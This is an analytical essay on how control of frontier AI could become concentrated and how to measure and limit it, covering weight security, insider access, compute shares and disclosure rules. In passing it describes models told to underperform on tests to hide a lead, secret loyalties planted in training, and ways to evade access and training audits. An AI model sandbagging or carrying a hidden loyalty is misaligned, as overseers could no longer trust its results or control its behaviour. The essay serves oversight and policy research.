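A limit on the most capable models seems more likely to narrow the leading developers' advantage than to widen it, as long as it covers the finished model and those developers don't also control who may enter the market. The risk of entrenchment depends mainly on who writes the rules. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In a 2023 essay for OpenAI, they and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI systems. The essay admitted that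 they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for that, and Altman and Brockman's new proposal doesn't include one.

### The holder is missing from every score

Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI's capabilities exceed people's, but power concentration depends on how much more people with the AI can do than people without it. An AI only slightly better than a skilled professional would meet quite a strict limit, and one company could still run a million copies of it that nobody else could match.

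None of the combination rules for P, Q and R addresses this, and better weights or a fifth domain wouldn't either. A general score can be evidence of a lead if someone compares the best internal model with the best public one. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Anthropic's new charts end with three unreleased models, and that the November one scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The charts show this lead, but they don't show whether ten people inside the company can use the model or several thousand, or who could order it to do something that its developers had trained the public version to refuse.

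In October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on the new Artificial Analysis index. Mowshowitz complained that nobody outside Google could use it yet. Giving everyone access would have changed the balance of power without changing the model's score.

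## How weight security and restricted release affect who holds power

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer usually guards the weights more strictly against theft and lets fewer people use the model. Weight security and restricted release keep dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists, but they can also leave the developer, and perhaps its government, as the only ones with those abilities.

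### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with guns. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND assigned each defense to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

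| Level | Whom the system can probably stop | Who could probably still take the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Professional hackers and everyone above them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Crime syndicates, insiders, states |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading state hacking groups |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | The most capable states, if they make it a top priority |
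| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Perhaps nobody |

At SL4, for example, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system. This slows theft because the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most one megabyte per second, a thief would have to copy undetected for about 23 days.

Security levels differ between frameworks. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new biological or chemical weapons, and for models past its automated-research threshold. These are recommendations for the whole industry. For models that pass the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it calls ASL-3 and designed mainly against thieves who don't work for a state. In April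 2026, Google DeepMind adopted a standard called "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that update, says the standard consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Anthropic's recommendation makes an exception for developers that belong to a credible industry-wide safety regime, which wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This makes sense if the worry is someone careless or malicious stealing the weights, since a company under the same rules would be neither. It also means the recommended security isn't meant to protect a leading developer's advantage over rivals that follow those rules.

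### Insiders, including the people in charge

Stopping outside thieves and stopping insiders require different measures. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 addresses them mainly by reducing the number of people who can access the weights and requiring those people to use software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive steps can also require more than one person's approval.

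Weight security can be very effective against a rogue employee. Suppose 40 people can each copy the weights alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to misuse them. The chance that at least one is willing is about 33%. If only ten people have access, it falls to about 10%. If two of those ten must cooperate to copy the weights, the chance that enough people are willing falls to about 0.4%.

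The last figure holds only if the two people decide independently, but a chief executive can tell both to approve, or replace the one who refuses. Cutting the number of people with access also removes potential witnesses. A developer can restrict access and still keep some potential witnesses by letting very few people copy the weights while letting many see who has used the model and what for.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard shows how a framework can discount insiders for good reasons that don't apply to the risk of concentrated power. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. That month, Anthropic revised the standard to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined by access rather than skill, as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.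 The revised standard still covered attempted theft by an accountant without such access, but not by the engineers who ran the model.

Anthropic explained that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) was more likely than theft to cause this. The few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to that risk, but a coup may need only one well-placed insider.

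Anthropic has not replaced the exclusion with a binding standard that covers these insiders. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 rewrite replaced fixed lists of controls for future models with arguments that a developer should be able to make. Restraining insiders up to the chief executive is now only an industry-wide recommendation for the automated-research threshold.

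In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims to have AI-searched logs of its development work in place by January 1, 2027, and to broadly harden its internal systems by July 2027. It expected to complete most of the roadmap's goals by the time AI could automate research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. But Anthropic declared that threshold met, based on expected models, on November 10, 2026, about seven weeks before the target date for the logs.

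Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company can always convince itself with a safety argument if it wants to badly enough. The objection is especially strong when the risk comes from insiders, because the chief executive helps decide whether the argument is adequate.

Strong security can still protect against some secret loyalties. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes the fear that very sophisticated attackers could modify its models after training and "co-opt" them. By October 2026, the company had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun to digitally sign all internal model traffic, and this revealed one rare, harmless glitch.

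This check should detect if someone swapped the approved model for a disloyal copy. It wouldn't detect a loyalty that an executive had arranged during training, because the approved weights would already be disloyal. Finding that would require examining the training. Anthropic ran a process that searched a sample of its later-stage training data for conflicts with its published principles for Claude. Anthropic says the process caught nothing beyond what existing reviews were already catching, so it no longer runs it routinely. A recent rerun also found nothing. Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, but we would also expect it to find nothing if nobody has tried to plant a loyalty yet, and part of its value is that anyone who did try would have to evade it.

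Weight security also offers little protection against a developer's own government, because a president who can order a company to hand over a model doesn't need to get past its encryption. In most of its analysis of state attackers, RAND assumes that a foreign country is trying to copy the weights in secret. But it also lists a military takeover among the ways to get them, and warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

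### Where stolen models go

Theft may spread power by giving a model a second holder, but better security changes who that holder is likely to be. A criminal gang might steal a model protected at SL2, while only a very capable state could steal one protected at SL4. Each improvement excludes the weakest thieves first, which does a lot to prevent terrorism but leaves the strongest potential holders still able to steal the model.

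A foreign intelligence agency with a stolen copy might limit what the developer's government could do abroad, but it is unlikely to share the copy with that country's courts, journalists or opposition parties, who need it to resist a takeover at home. Theft could also create a second concentration of power without ending the first. *Securing AI from exfiltration* includes a scenario in which a state uses a stolen model in its military, surveillance and economy to establish lasting totalitarian rule.

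RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that better methods for building AI are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads rather than held in a single file. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. When employees change jobs, rivals can learn these methods without stealing a model, which tends to narrow the leads some companies have over others.

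RAND proposes five security levels for this know-how as well. Strict secrecy could stop dangerous methods from spreading, but it would also preserve the leading developer's advantage. Secrecy might also make staff less willing to discuss their work with colleagues or outsiders, and so make misconduct harder to notice. A developer could reduce this harm by exempting reports of misconduct from its secrecy rules, as long as the person who receives them doesn't answer to the executive they concern.

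### One well-guarded project or several

Keeping a model unreleased doesn't protect it from states. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that companies' internal models will become attractive targets for Chinese theft and sabotage. Defending several companies against a determined state is expensive, and some people conclude from this that Western countries should merge their efforts into one heavily guarded project.

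Davidson and Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines whether combining Western efforts to build AGI, or AI with roughly human-level general ability, would improve security. A single project would have fewer separate systems to protect, more money to spend on security and access to the government's best defenses. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might try harder and start earlier. If it grew big enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

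If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 41%. A single project could be a more attractive target, with a 20% chance of theft, and a theft would still be less likely overall. But the thief would have a copy of the only system of its kind, whereas if one of five similar companies were robbed, the other four could match what the thief got.

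Davidson and Hadshar expect centralization to make theft harder for most groups, but possibly not for China, which has the resources and would have a stronger motive. They also doubt that centralization would slow the race. It would end most competition between Western companies, but China might centralize in response, and a government that had merged its companies to beat China could find it politically difficult to pause.

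They are more confident that one project would concentrate power. No Western rival would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and secret loyalties would probably be easier to install undetected. The project would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would be more closely tied to the government, because a president can follow one project more closely than five.

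A government could try to avoid these problems by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by barring the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But Forethought points out that a powerful project might later get the government to drop these policies. Separate companies, by contrast, sell access because they would otherwise lose business to rivals. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralization would be bad on balance, though they stress that they are very unsure.

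People who favor a single project can reasonably reply that many developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. *AI centralization and the One Ring* concedes this, even though it deliberately argues only against centralization. If the gravest danger is an AI that escapes human control, a single careful project might be worth the political risk.

The case for merging AI companies into one project depends largely on whether several companies could be about as secure as one. A government could offer its defenses to all of them, or require a high standard of security and let each company pay to meet it. Davidson and Hadshar think companies might comply because the profits from selling advanced AI would be so large. If they are right, most of the security is possible without a merger, and the remaining reason for one project is safety coordination. If only a national project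 could reach something like SL5, choosing between one project and several would be much harder.

### Open weights as a counterweight

A developer can also spread a capability on purpose by publishing the model's weights. Users can then run the model on their own or rented computers without sharing their data with the developer. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that this protects confidentiality but makes misuse harder to monitor.

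The privacy and independence of running a model themselves would matter a great deal to people resisting a takeover. An opposition party that uses a company's online service has to trust the company not to read its plans, weaken its model or close its account. Nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Modest use is also affordable. In 2024, RAND cited an estimate that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, would have cost less than $5,000.

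As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. With a lag of that size, opponents still have capable tools while AI progresses at its usual pace. But the gap that matters for a coup is between open models and the developer's internal models. If open models are six months behind public ones and public ones are three months behind internal ones, anyone who relies on open weights is nine months behind the developer. At the ninefold pace in Davidson's forecast, the developer would make nearly seven years of normal progress in those nine months.

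Open weights would also do little to reduce inequality in computing power. Their supply depends on developers, who may stop publishing weights once their models become valuable or dangerous enough. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises a similar problem for a project that gets far ahead of everyone else. The project could give power back by publishing its model or handing the weights to political leaders, but that would be its own choice.

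The strongest objection to open release is that it gives everyone the weapons-related abilities too. Users can strip out a model's refusals, and the developer can't add a filter later. Open weights therefore work best for skills with little proliferation risk, such as legal research and forecasting, but a general model usually has riskier skills as well. Publishing a somewhat older or deliberately limited model is a compromise, but it gives opponents a less capable model.

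### Who had access in 2026

Several events in 2026 show how quickly the set of people who can use a powerful model can change.

| Date | What somebody restricted or released | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic and organizations it selected |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class | The public, with safeguards |
| June 12 to July 1 | Anthropic's two most advanced models | No customers |
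| From June | Leading models before their release | Developers and, if they agreed, the US government |
| August 7 to September 3 | OpenAI's Astra | OpenAI and any testers it admitted |
| December | New cryptographic weaknesses | Restricted groups at Anthropic and OpenAI, with the government informed |

In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, but gave it to selected organizations to secure their own software. The program, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The safety benefit was probably considerable, because these organizations run systems that huge numbers of people depend on and could look for flaws before criminals had a comparable model.

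Glasswing was also better for the balance of power than complete secrecy, since large outside companies could see what the model did. But Anthropic chose those companies for the importance of their software. A legislature, a court or a small country that wanted to protect its own systems had no right to join. For about two months, a private company decided who could prepare for a new kind of attack. Nobody has shown that it abused this position, and the partners could protect many people outside the program by fixing widely used software.

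The monopoly weakened on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This restriction is more precise than withholding the whole model, because the public gets most of the general ability. Anyone who can use the model without those safeguards still has an advantage, but only on the rerouted requests.

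Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this and similar interventions as a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal kept the models from foreign adversaries for 19 days, but also from every customer who used them for defense. Anthropic kept the weights, so the gap in access between the company and the public widened immediately.

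The episode showed that even a leading AI company has to obey the government, which is somewhat reassuring if the worry is that a company might try to become more powerful than the state. It also showed that an administration can cut off everyone else's access to the best tools at short notice, which could help a president who planned to ignore an election result.

A June executive order added another kind of unequal access. Under a framework the order calls voluntary, developers would let the government use top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, although OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Early access gives officials time to test for dangers and warn operators of important systems. It also means the developer is no longer the only one who knows what the model can do.

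It could also give the executive branch an advantage over Congress, the courts and the public, depending on what officials may do with the models. The advantage is small if they can only run safety tests, but if they can also use the models for intelligence or political strategy, 30 days would be worth nine months of normal progress at the ninefold pace. Outsiders can't easily tell which uses are allowed, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

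OpenAI's handling of Astra casts doubt on whether thresholds determine access. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public without a cyber threshold, while OpenAI released Astra two days after placing it at the highest one. OpenAI said such models should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them, and that it wanted to deploy them broadly. However, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, a delay that affected the company as well as the public.

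The latest case concerns knowledge instead of a model. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, the two companies said they had restricted access to weaknesses their AI had found and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They had already told the government, and say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause this work and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies' statement announced no pause.

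The safety case for temporary secrecy is strong here, because publishing an attack before anyone has a replacement could expose private messages and bank records. But someone who knows how to break a widely used code can read what others believe is secret, and the victims won't know they need to change anything. The NSA also has mixed incentives, since it protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. If its small team did all further work, few people outside the government could tell whether it was fixing weaknesses or saving them to use for spying.

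The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, keeping weaknesses secret helps mainly by giving people time to build and adopt replacements. Secrecy that continues beyond that protects the public less over time and increasingly benefits whoever knows the weaknesses.

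## Measuring who controls frontier AI and how exclusively

Researchers can measure control of AI between organizations, between a developer and the public, and inside a single organization. They have decent public data on the first, but most of the data needed for the other two is in developers' own records. Those records may be controlled by the same people who researchers worry could gain too much power.

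### How far ahead the leader is

A capability lead is easiest to understand in months. Testers can take a rival's current best score and look up when the leader first reached it. If the rival scores 160 on an index and the leader first reached that score four months ago, the leader is four months ahead.

The time since the leader had the rival's current score measures only the past lag. How long the rival will need to reach the leader's current score matters more for the balance of power. Suppose the rival scores 160 and gains one point a month, while the leader scores 196 and has gained nine points a month since it passed 160. The rival is four months behind by the first measure and 36 months behind by the second. Only the first can be calculated from past scores without a forecast, so testers should also report the gap in points and each company's recent pace.

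Anyone can collect the scores of public models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches that score and is three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), although its first users seemed less impressed than the scores would suggest. The gap between the two companies' public models is therefore close to zero, which fits Cotra's judgment in June that the top three companies were within a few months of one another.

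The lead between companies' internal models could be quite different from the lead between their released ones, and nobody publishes regular figures that would show it. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate their lead when they are raising money and to hide it when they face a rule about leads. To hide it, a company could leave its best model out of the comparison or tell it to do badly on the tests.

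A related measure is the number of comparable developers, which depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count as comparable. If five developers, including the leader, are 0, 2, 3, 7 and 9 months behind, three are comparable under a six-month margin and all five under a nine-month margin. The margin should also shrink when progress speeds up. Six months of normal progress takes about 20 days at nine times the normal pace, so with that margin the leader would have no comparable rivals, because the closest is two months behind.

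The count also varies by ability. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, used security patches that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Anyone who can download the model and spend $1,000 therefore has this ability, however few companies are at the frontier.

### Who has the computing power

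Shares of compute show how many copies of a model each holder could run. Chipmakers know what they sold, and cloud companies know what they installed. Outsiders can estimate both from company accounts, trade records and satellite images of data centers.

Estimates of each country's share of AI compute don't all measure the same thing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) says the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. Bogaart and colleagues found that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to sites in the United States and about 10% to sites in China. The two sets of figures are a year apart, and the first measures control while the second measures location. These can differ because an American company can own a data center in Malaysia, and a foreign company can rent chips in Texas.

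Renting also makes each company's share of computing capacity ambiguous. Stead and Hobbs put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over two-thirds, but these companies rent much of their capacity to others. The customer decides what the chips do each day, while the owner can cut the customer off. Someone worried about a secret project would therefore count the chips as the customer's, while someone worried about who could shut down everybody else's AI would count them as the owner's.

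Any of these figures will soon be out of date. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company with 10% of the world's compute that bought nothing for a year would end up with about 3%. Leading developers' compute spending is also growing at different rates. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares Anthropic's fourfold annual growth with OpenAI's threefold growth. If both rates continued for two years, Anthropic's spending would rise 16-fold and OpenAI's ninefold.

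Raw computing speed can also be a misleading measure. Bogaart and colleagues note that newer hardware may improve much more at running models than in raw speed. A company with the latest chips could therefore have a larger share of the world's AI labor than of the world's computing power. It could also lower its apparent share by renting chips through subsidiaries or partners in several countries.

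### Five companies, or one government

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

**index = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²**

Squaring each holder's share gives large holders much more weight than small ones. The index ranges from near 0, for very many tiny holders, to 10,000, for a single holder. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same index.

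| Who can direct the compute | Shares (%) | Index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal companies | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2,000 | 5 |
| One large company and four small ones | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Five equal companies, but one government can command three of them | 60, 20, 20 | 4,400 | 2.3 |
| Five equal companies, but one government can command all of them | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |

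The companies' shares are identical in the first, third and fourth rows, so an analyst who knew only the market data would report 2,000 for each. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so even one split equally among five companies would qualify. But US competition authorities chose that threshold to assess competition between sellers, and nobody has worked out what level would be dangerous for a democracy.

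Real data show how much the grouping matters. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have two-thirds of the world's compute, they contribute about 1,480 to the index if their shares are equal, and more if they are not. When compute is grouped by country, the American and Chinese shares that Bogaart and colleagues report contribute about 5,300. Both figures include many of the same chips.

Deciding which grouping is right is much harder, because a government's power to command a company depends partly on the law and partly on who would obey. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the US government could take over a company by seizing its stock. The Constitution requires "just compensation" but otherwise doesn't limit what kind of property the government can take. In his simplest example, the government pays $200 million to take control of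 a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. He thinks the government might get Anthropic for well below the $1.4 trillion valuation at which the company hoped to go public, though shareholders could fight over the price in court.

A government can also direct a company without owning it. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's article, thinks partial or full nationalization is more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalization, the executive branch might control model releases and decide in detail what the models are trained to value.

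Still, "the government" is rarely one person. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. An index of 10,000 is about right if the president can command the five companies and ignore the other branches. It is too high if the president needs Congress to fund a takeover and the courts to allow it, because control is then shared among branches that can disagree. An analyst could calculate the index both ways and report the range. For the United States that range would be very wide, which seems to reflect real uncertainty about who would control the companies.

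Ownership also complicates the count, though less seriously. Siegler (2026) notes in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that large technology companies have big stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which he sees as hedges in case their own AI disappoints. The stakes aren't controlling, so the index shouldn't merge the investors with the developers. But an investor that also supplies a developer's chips has some influence over it, so the index shouldn't treat the two as entirely independent.

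The index can also be low in one part of the industry and high in another. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four futures for the AI market and finds a risk of excessive concentration in each, though in different places. In one, many companies build capable models, which become cheap and interchangeable, but the models still run on a few companies' cloud infrastructure. An index of model developers would be low in that future despite the concentration in cloud infrastructure. Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four futures, which is a reason to calculate an index for them whatever happens to developers.

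Finally, companies with equal compute can differ in how efficiently they use it. If one of the five equal companies discovers how to run a model with a tenth of the compute its rivals need, it can run ten times as many AI workers as each of them, or about 71% of the total. The index for AI labor then jumps from 2,000 to about 5,300, while the index for compute stays at 2,000. The company might prefer to keep the discovery secret, and nobody could detect it from chip sales.

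### What the public can't use yet

The internal-external gap is how far the models a developer uses internally are ahead of those outsiders can use, in time or in ability. The developer can measure both, because it knows when staff first used each model and can run the same tests on internal and public versions.

The gap between a developer's internal models and public ones is better measured by how long the developer has had a model that outperforms everything the public can get than by the average delay between first internal use and public release. The average can be badly wrong because it leaves out models the developer hasn't released. Suppose a developer released three models after 2, 2 and 3 months, and has been using a fourth, better than anything public, internally for ten months. The average delay is 2.3 months, but the public is ten months behind. The comparison should include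 other companies' products, since a developer gains little from withholding a model if a rival sells one just as good.

Current figures are patchy. In 2026, outsiders waited about two months after Claude Mythos Preview was announced for a public model of its class. They waited at least 27 days for OpenAI's Astra after the company said it couldn't rule out a Critical cyber rating. Both are minimums, because staff were presumably using the models before those dates. The loss curves that Anthropic published in December, which end with three unreleased models, are more useful because they show a difference in ability. But one chart from one company isn't a series anyone can follow over time.

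Developers could shrink the measured gap without sharing much. A company might nominally release a model but charge a prohibitive price, or limit each customer to a few questions a day. It might sell a version that spends less time reasoning than the internal one, or keep the best supporting software for itself. To catch this, testers would need to compare what a well-funded outsider and a member of staff can each accomplish in a week. Developers could also dispute when a model begins to exist, since a company that continuously updates one internal system could say it has no finished model to report.

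Cotra expects that any rule linking internal models to public ones would need a third party to verify compliance. The measurement alone would also need outside verification, since a developer could leave a model off the list. Auditors would have to see the records of every large training run and check that each resulting model is listed.

### What companies must disclose about internal use

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must include how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is an improvement on 2025, when American developers had no such duty.

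The summaries won't reveal much about power, however. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through routes such as weapons, cyberattacks or an AI that escapes control. That definition wouldn't cover a chief executive's use of an exclusive model for lobbying and legal strategy. The law doesn't require companies to report how many people can use a model or how far it is ahead of the public version. Companies submit the summaries confidentially, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so rivals and journalists can't use them to check anything.

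The law's cut-off for frontier models is 10²⁶ training operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, so a very capable internal model might not count as a frontier model.

The EU's code of practice requires somewhat more useful information. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on each model they put on the European market. The report describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models. It also lists the versions in use and explains how their safeguards differ, which could show that staff have a version that accepts requests the public version refuses.

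But a company owes this report when it brings a model to market, and the most worrying model may be one it never sells. The AI Act's preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes can fall outside the rules if those processes aren't essential to a product the company provides to others and don't affect people's rights. The code is also voluntary, and the reports go to a regulator.

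Both regimes already have a channel for companies to report on internal models. Regulators could improve the regimes by adding a few numbers to these reports: the best internal and public scores on the same tests, the date staff first used each model, how many people can run it without the usual restrictions, and how much compute internal work uses.

### Control inside a company

In a company with thousands of employees, only a handful may be able to misuse its AI without anyone noticing. Davidson and colleagues point out that executives or officials could demand exclusive access on grounds of security or productivity, which would sound reasonable to most of their coworkers. Three measures would help show whether this had happened.

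| Measure | Records that show it | How to test it | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people who can run an unrestricted model unmonitored | Access permissions and usage logs | Give a tester an executive's permissions and see whether anyone notices | Share an account, or keep a copy on machines without logs |
| Fewest people who can direct a large amount of compute | Job records and cloud bills | Match every chip to work that an auditor can inspect | Label a secret project as routine training |
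| Fewest people who can change a model's training | Records of code, data and approvals | Plant a harmless change and see whether reviewers find it | Have AI agents approve one another's changes |

No leading developer appears to publish any of these numbers. A developer's security and infrastructure teams could probably work out the first in a few days, but they report to the executives in question.

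The best number in the first row is zero, because it means everyone is watched, but the worst is probably one. A fall from thirty to one would look like better security in most audits, but it would remove potential witnesses and raise the danger of a coup. Auditors should therefore record who these people are and whom they answer to, as well as how many there are.

A measure of who can use a frontier model should count more than the people with official permission. An administrator who isn't on the approved list but can add themselves to it has access, and so does a chief executive who can tell the administrator to add them. This is why Davidson and colleagues want security that holds up against senior executives, and why a test with real permissions is better evidence of who has access than a copy of the policy.

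Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share information about how they use compute. An outside auditor could get the total from the chip supplier or cloud company, then check how much of it the developer can account for. Large budgets make this difficult. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by You's estimate. An auditor who could account for such spending to within 5% could still miss a secret project costing $200 million a quarter. This kind of audit could rule out a plan to divert half of a company's data centers, but a small group with good algorithms might need far less compute than that.

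Power over training matters because someone who changes a model's loyalties can affect everyone who uses it. This power should be measured by the size of the smallest group that could alter a model's training and get the result approved. Requiring two people to sign off raises that size from one to two, unless one of them can fire the other. If the same researcher directs both the AI agent that writes a change and the agent that reviews it, the group still has one member, regardless of how many approvals are in the log.

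Planted changes are a good test because they measure what reviewers catch in practice. Testers could, for example, train a model to answer in verse when someone mentions a particular river. Companies would need to run many such tests, because even if reviewers caught all of 20 planted changes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Real plotters would also try harder to hide a secret loyalty than testers do to hide a harmless behavior. Davidson and colleagues would add audits of the model, its training data and its training code.

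### Which holders matter most

Knowing who is most likely to seize power would help in choosing among the many possible measures. The most detailed recent attempt to work this out is *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), which the research group Forethought also carried in its newsletter. nonplus estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

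The 23% figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The probability of this danger is lower for readers who doubt either assumption. With an 80% chance of superintelligence and, given that, a 50% chance of solving alignment, the overall probability would be about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). This excludes cases where someone takes power with misaligned AI and keeps it for a while.

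A majority of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. (The wording is slightly ambiguous, but this reading fits nonplus's explanation, which is that a company has to get past its own government.)

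These estimates are largely judgments. nonplus gives wide ranges and says they combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates. Splitting a question into smaller guesses can expose a bad assumption, but the result still rests on guesses, so the difference between 23% and, say, 15% or 35% means little. The ranking of the holders is more useful because people can check the argument behind it, which is that governments have armies, courts and police, and companies mostly don't.

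If the ranking is right, the usual comparisons between companies miss most of the risk and could even be misleading. Suppose Chinese developers caught up with American ones. The lead would shrink and the number of comparable developers would rise. If the two countries also came to split their combined 82% of compute evenly, their contribution to the index by country would fall from about 5,300 to about 3,400. By all three measures, power would appear to be spreading out, even as nonplus's first route became more likely. Compute is a rough guide to how soon China could catch up. China has 10% of compute to America's 72%, so it would need nearly three years to draw level if its total doubled relative to America's every year, although better algorithms or stolen models could make the gap in compute matter less.

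To measure a head of government's control over frontier AI, analysts would need to know which companies that leader can command and through whom. Procurement records, contract terms and legislative inquiries would reveal part of this. They would not reveal an informal understanding between a president and a chief executive, and at best a few legislators could see classified contracts.

The 8% estimate for company leaders depends on the government being able to see a company becoming too powerful and to stop it. Cotra describes how that could fail if AI progress is fast. A company could keep its most advanced AI internal and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the US military. The better a developer can hide its internal models, the more the 8% looks like an underestimate. Giving a government a clear view of those models would reduce that risk. But if only the head of government has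 that view, they can more easily pick the right company to team up with, so legislators and courts would need to see the same numbers.

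## Rules triggered by control as well as capability

Once outsiders can measure leads and access, lawmakers can attach duties to both. A control-based trigger depends on who can direct an AI system and how exclusively, as well as on what the system can do. Most proposals for such triggers come from researchers, though Anthropic has published a recommendation that partly follows this approach.

### Selling whatever a company uses internally

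In June 2026, Cotra proposed requiring AI companies to let anyone buy access to any model they use internally. Her brief proposal sets no minimum capability level or grace period, so internal use alone would trigger the requirement, and a company would have to put a model on sale as soon as its staff started using it. To check compliance, the outside verifier Cotra wants could compare the company's usage logs with its list of products.

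The company could stay ahead of rival developers under this rule, but its leaders couldn't keep the benefits to themselves, because a newspaper or an opposition party could rent the same model. A company that didn't want to sell access to a model could comply by not using it, which would also close the gap between the models available to insiders and outsiders.

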